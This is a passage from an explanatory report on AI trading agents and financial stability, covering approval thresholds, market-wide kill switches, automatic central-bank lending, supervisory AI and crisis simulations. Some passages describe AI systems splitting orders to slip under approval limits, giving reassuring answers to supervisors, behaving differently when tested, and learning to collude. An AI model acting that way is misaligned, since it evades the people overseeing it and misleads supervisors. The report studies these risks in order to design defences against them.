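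p × d × ℓ × S > D, or S > D / (p × d × ℓ).

As a made-up example, suppose 2% of purchases are bad, the approver catches 30% of them, a bad purchase loses 20% of the money, and the delay costs $1 million. The threshold is then about $830 million. If more time or better information let the approver catch 60%, it would fall to about $420 million. In a slow decline like the yen's in 2026, where a delay might cost only $100,000, the threshold would be about $83 million even if the approver caught only 30%. A bank should therefore ask for approval of much smaller purchases in a long decline than in a sudden crash. The formula leaves out good purchases that the approver wrongly refuses, which would raise the threshold.

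The threshold has to apply to a running total. If it applied to single orders, a program could buy $800 million in 16 lots of $50 million without anyone's approval. A learning system might discover this by trial and error, since orders that need no signature go through faster and so tend to score better. A 24-hour total would prevent that but still let the program spend just under the threshold every night, so the bank also needs a weekly or monthly cap.

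Requiring approval for orders above a threshold might have improved the sale that began the 2010 Flash Crash. The fund company's order was worth $4.1 billion, and a reviewer would have had time to ask why it had no price limit. A person should also approve any increase in the limits themselves. Citigroup's traders changed one of their limits hundreds of times without the required permission. Such changes are seldom urgent, and a day's delay would have done little harm.

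### A market-wide stop on AI trading

Breeden also raised the possibility of circuit breakers or kill switches that would limit or stop trading across a market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Existing kill switches stop one firm's orders, and her speech did not explain how a market-wide stop would work. In September, the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, called for an AI kill switch ahead of regulation (Popowicz, 2026, *Bailey calls for AI kill switch ahead of regulation*).

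Exchanges would first have to identify which orders come from AI. EU law already requires them to be able to recognise algorithmic orders, using labels that trading firms attach. Those labels cover fixed formulas as well as neural networks. If only neural networks had to stop, firms would argue about borderline cases such as the treasurer's formula with machine-learned forecasts, and some would redesign their systems to avoid the label.

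A stop could also remove the buyers that a falling market needs. The table shows two imaginary markets, with amounts in millions of dollars, and assumes other traders don't change their orders.

| | AI traders supply most of the bids | AI traders do most of the selling |
|---|---|---|
| All bids | 100 | 100 |
| Bids from AI | 60 | 20 |
| All sell orders | 80 | 130 |
| Sell orders from AI | 20 | 70 |
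| Bids minus sales before the stop | +20 | −30 |
| Bids minus sales after the stop | −20 | +20 |

The stop removes AI traders' buying as well as their selling, so it helps only if they are selling more than they are buying. An authority would have to establish this within seconds. On 6 May 2010, so many firms switched off their own programs that some shares had almost no genuine bids left. A compulsory stop on all programs would have made that worse.

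Blocking only the sales would not solve this, because a market maker buys expecting to sell again shortly, and a firm that can't sell will soon stop bidding. Traders who expected a block would also try to sell before it, as they probably did before China's halts in 2016.

A narrower stop would be more useful. If a fault in one widely used model caused the selling, an authority could suspend only the trading systems built on that model and let the rest keep bidding. The authority would need an up-to-date register of which firms use which models, and firms would need another way to manage their positions during the suspension. The stop would still be weakest in the currency market, where no single authority controls all the platforms.

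### Central-bank help that starts automatically

Danielsson and Uthemann argue that AI could shorten a crisis from days or weeks to minutes or hours, and that central banks that decide case by case may then act too late. They propose triggered facilities, lending or purchase programmes that start automatically when published conditions are met.

A central bank could announce in advance who can borrow from a lending facility, what collateral they must pledge, the interest rate and the maximum amount. It would also publish a trigger, such as the gap between buying and selling prices for government bonds staying at four times its normal width for ten minutes. When that happened, the facility would open and approved firms could borrow without asking an official. It would close once the market had been normal for a set time.

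A facility's promise to lend may matter more than its loans. In Danielsson and Uthemann's model, a system with a resilience of 0.12 fails if all the investors are AI, because the threshold is then 0.20. A facility that could make up for withdrawals by another tenth of investors would raise the system's resilience to 0.22. Investors who knew this would have little reason to run, so the facility might never have to lend.

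A discretionary rescue can take days, as it did in Britain's government bond crisis of September 2022. The government announced large tax cuts on Friday 23 September without explaining how it would pay for them, and bond prices fell. Pension funds that had borrowed against their bonds had to find more collateral, so they sold bonds, which pushed prices down further. The Bank of England announced on Wednesday 28 September that it would buy bonds, and it bought £19.3 billion worth over 13 working days. Responding within five days was quick for a committee, but many of the funds would have run out of collateral if prices had fallen as far in an hour.

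In January 2025 the Bank opened applications for a facility for lending to pension funds and insurers against government bonds. The Bank approves borrowers and sets the terms beforehand, but its officials decide when to activate the facility. Danielsson and Uthemann's proposal would automate activation.

Economists worry about moral hazard, the tendency to take more risk when someone else will bear part of the loss. Central banks often respond by charging a high interest rate on emergency loans, but this may do little to discourage it. Suppose a fund keeps £10 million in cash as a precaution and could earn one percentage point more by investing it. Holding the cash costs the fund £100,000 a year in lost income. Borrowing £10 million from the facility for two weeks at two points above the market rate would cost about £7,700 in extra interest. If a crisis happened once every ten years, that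 would average £770 a year. The fund would be over £99,000 a year better off investing its cash and relying on the central bank.

A better answer is to make firms pay before the crisis. The central bank could admit only funds that keep a minimum amount of cash, or charge an annual fee for access. In the example, a fee of 1% of the amount a fund may borrow would cancel the saving.

Firms could also try to set off the trigger, for instance by cancelling orders to widen the gap between buying and selling prices. Measuring many bonds over a longer period makes this harder but also delays the help. A ten-minute average would be fast enough for pension funds but useless against the steepest part of the pound's fall in 2016. Lending also offers less to a manipulator than buying at a fixed price. The Moscow banks that bought dollars at the Russian central bank's ceiling in 2002 made an immediate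 profit when the ceiling moved, while a firm that set off a lending facility would get only an expensive loan.

Lending is also easier to automate than currency intervention because a false alarm costs less. If a broken price feed opens the facility, borrowers still have to repay the money with interest, and the collateral protects the central bank if they don't. If the same fault makes a central bank spend its dollars, the bank can only buy them back at the market price. But the collateral must still cover the loan if its price falls. A central bank that lends £95 against £100 of bonds will lose money if the borrower fails and the bonds have fallen by more than 5%. Long-dated British bonds fell by much more than that within days in September 2022.

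A triggered facility can't help without sound collateral. No lending rule could have saved TerraUSD on reasonable terms, because its backing was a token whose value disappeared in the same run.

### Supervisors with AI of their own

Danielsson and Uthemann propose that authorities build their own AI systems and connect them directly to those of private firms and other authorities. A supervisor with access to all the firms' systems might see that 40 of them are about to make the same trade, which an approver at a single firm can't see.

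The supervisor's system could then query each firm's system about what it would do if government bonds fell 3% in ten minutes. If ten firms each planned to sell £200 million, and normal bids came to £1 billion, the supervisor would know that the plans could not all succeed, even though no single plan would look alarming. A central bank could use the same connection to test a planned intervention by checking how firms would respond to it. Regulators could also use it to help look for programs that have learned to hold back from competing.

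Firms have reason to resist, because a leak of their trading plans would let others trade ahead of them. A firm might also train its system to give reassuring answers. The supervisor could compare those answers with what the firm did on the next turbulent day and penalise large, unexplained differences. Some differences may be innocent, though, because a system that keeps learning can change its response between the question and the event.

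Central banks already use machine learning to find anomalies and emerging risks. Tobias Adrian of the International Monetary Fund gives examples from France, Portugal, Germany and Japan in *How Central Banks Can Contain Financial Stability Risks as AI Accelerates Change* (2026). Breeden imagines a "digital twin" of the financial system, a detailed simulation in which a central bank could explore how a situation might go wrong.

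A firm or supervisor could also use one AI system to judge another's proposed trades before they take effect. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together markets regulators, has discussed AI that judges AI. Such a judge can work at the speed of the trading system, which a person can't. But it helps only if it makes different mistakes. If each system misses a fraction m of faults, and ρ measures how far their misses coincide, from 0 (independently) to 1 (always), the fraction that both miss is

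m² + ρ × m × (1 − m).

Suppose two systems each miss 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, 1% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their misses, ρ, is 0.5, then 5.5% get past both. If ρ is 1, 10% do, so the second system adds nothing. Two systems built on the same underlying model, or trained on the same calm years, could easily have a ρ close to 1 in a crisis.

A supervisor could measure how often two systems miss the same faults, at least for known kinds of fault, by planting 1,000 bad orders in a test. If each system missed 100 and their failures were independent, both would miss about ten of the same orders. If both missed the same 55, the second system would be a much weaker check than it looked. The supervisor could then replace it with one from another supplier or add simple fixed checks, which at least fail for different reasons.

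Adrian warns that relying too heavily on automated output can create blind spots during stress, and argues that AI should add to supervisors' judgement without replacing it. He also warns authorities against favouring a small set of approved AI providers, because firms would then depend on the same systems. Strict testing could create the same dependence if only two or three suppliers can afford to pass. Each system may then be safer while the market becomes more likely to fail all at once.

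A supervisor's system that could halt trading by itself would also need oversight. If it misclassified ordinary selling as a run and stopped 40 firms from trading, it could cause the crisis it was meant to prevent. Until it had a long track record, it would be safer to let it only raise alarms and impose brief pauses that are easy to reverse, and to leave any other decision to halt trading to people.

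### Rehearsing a crisis

The Bank of England already runs simulations in which financial firms say how they would respond to a shock, learn what the others would do, and then reconsider. About 50 banks, insurers, funds and other firms took part in the first, which ended in 2024. Breeden argues that AI makes such exercises more important and should change how central banks run them.

A small example shows why the later rounds matter. Suppose bad news lowers bond prices by 3%. Firms respond by selling, and every one-point fall leads to sales that lower the price by another k points. The total fall is

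3 + 3k + 3k² + … = 3 / (1 − k),

provided k is below 1. If k is 0.5, the 3% shock becomes a 6% fall. If AI agents sell more readily and raise k to 0.8, it becomes 15%. At 1 or above, the selling doesn't die out until something else stops it. Asking firms only about the original shock would reveal the first round of sales and miss the rest. The formula also gives regulators a way to compare remedies, since a limit on selling or a lending facility should lower k.

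The Bank's Project Logos simulations, in which Germany's Bundesbank also takes part, are meant to show which design features of AI agents lead to herding. Breeden says such simulations can also test whether markets that use agents are resilient enough and whether they need a market-wide stop.

A simulation might have exposed the weakness in MakerDAO's auctions before March 2020. If it had combined a 40% fall in the price of ether with delays to most transactions and the loss of two of the four main bidders, it would probably have shown the remaining bidders winning auctions with bids of zero. But a simulation covers only the combinations that somebody has thought to include, and this one is easier to identify in hindsight.

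AI agents may also behave differently when tested. Breeden cites evidence that some models do, so an agent could trade cautiously in the simulation and aggressively in the market. The best remedy is to test the versions that firms have deployed, give them data that looks like an ordinary trading day, and later check the simulation's predictions against real behaviour.

The results will also go out of date quickly. Breeden says that by 2024 the length of the software tasks that the latest models could complete was doubling about every four months, or growing eightfold in a year. Trading skill may not grow as fast, but a board that relied on last year's simulation could be relying on a test of a very different system. The board should repeat the test after every important update, at least for systems allowed to spend large amounts.

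### Reporting near misses

Serious failures are too rare for most firms to learn from their own. Suppose 100 firms each have two near misses a year, and one near miss in a hundred becomes a serious failure. The industry would have two serious failures a year, but each firm would average one every 50 years. If the firms pooled their near misses, they could study 200 cases every year.

Regulators could require a report whenever an automatic block stops an order far above its intended size, someone uses a kill switch, an agent tries to exceed its permissions, or an alarm fails. Such reports might have drawn attention to the problems that preceded several failures in this field. Knight Capital's system sent 97 e-mails about an error before the market opened, and AllPath's screens showed inactive strategies as normal for days. Knight would also have needed a faster internal alarm, because a report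 could not have reached a regulator in time to save it, but other firms with unused code on their servers would have benefited.

The industry already learns some of these lessons from investigations, but slowly. British regulators took two years to publish their findings on Citigroup's mistaken order.

Firms may hide near misses if a report can lead to a fine. In the US, pilots and other aviation staff have been able to report safety problems confidentially since 1976 to NASA, which doesn't regulate them. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that people report promptly. A financial version could do the same, without protecting deliberate manipulation. Too many reports would be as useless as the 711 warnings on the Citigroup trader's screen, so regulators would have to define near misses narrowly and publish the patterns they found.

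### What the official bodies recommend

Five bodies issued advice on AI in finance between December 2025 and November 2026. Many of the differences in their advice arise because they wrote for different audiences.

In June, the Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, proposed 12 "sound practices" for the use of AI by financial firms. It planned to publish the final version in October. Orrick's *Financial Stability Board publishes report on ‘sound’ AI practices for financial institutions* (2026) lists human oversight among them, along with board responsibility, risk assessment and explainability. The FSB says the practices are not an international standard and were not written for the recent risks from the most advanced models. GMT8 Press' *Global regulatory agencies are calling for stronger oversight of AI* (2026) reports that the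 FSB also warned that the risks from autonomous AI could appear "very quickly", which makes human oversight harder.

IOSCO's toolkit, published in May, is for the regulators who inspect firms. It is non-binding and covers everything from older machine learning to AI agents, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report supervisory toolkit for AI use in capital markets* (2026). Citi's *Global Trustee and Fiduciary Services Bite-Sized Issue 6 2026* (2026) describes the toolkit's three layers as risk areas to consider, tools for overseeing firms, and indicators of how much AI firms use. The tools cover governance, suppliers, disclosure and record-keeping.

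*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine, Peltonen and Sánchez Serrano, December 2025) goes furthest in suggesting changes to the rules themselves. The report comes from the scientific committee of the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for threats to the EU's financial system.

| Body | Main audience | Main recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| IOSCO, May 2026 | Markets regulators | Use a common set of questions, records and indicators to inspect firms' AI |
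| FSB, June 2026 | Boards and senior managers | Adopt 12 voluntary practices, including human oversight |
| IMF (Adrian), July 2026 | Central banks and supervisors | Map shared models and suppliers; include the speed and interaction of AI systems in stress tests; set minimum standards for key providers |
| ESRB scientific committee, December 2025 | EU legislators and authorities | Adjust capital and liquidity requirements, circuit breakers and central-bank facilities; label products that use AI; make providers and users bear some of the risk |
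| Bank of England, November 2026 | Firms and regulators | Strengthen safeguards as agents gain authority and independence |

The FSB's practices would be most useful for preventing failures inside a single firm, such as those at Knight and Citigroup. They would do less to prevent many properly working systems from selling at once, which Adrian considers a more likely cause of future flash crashes than coding errors. He and the ESRB's committee therefore want the authorities to do more. The committee's approach is also more expensive for firms, because higher capital requirements apply even in quiet years, whereas firms can avoid the cost of the FSB's practices by declining to adopt them.

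The FSB and IOSCO offer tools that fit within current frameworks, while Breeden doubts that those frameworks will be enough for autonomous agents. The FSB's support for human oversight may be compatible with her view of the human in the loop, since people can oversee a system without approving each action. Under a voluntary list of practices, each firm decides whether oversight includes that approval.

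The November recommendation from the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee comes closest to a general principle for replacing sign-off. Under it, an agent that drafts advice would need few safeguards, one that trades within a small cap would need more, and one that could commit a country's reserves would need the most. It doesn't cover how an agent should earn more authority. For that, performance in simulated stress would be a better test than time without an accident.

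The committee also identified unresolved questions about liability and compensation when automated transactions go wrong, according to Business Quarter. Firms will need to determine which system started a transaction, whom it represented and what authority it had. A central bank would need a record of the same details for every automated purchase.
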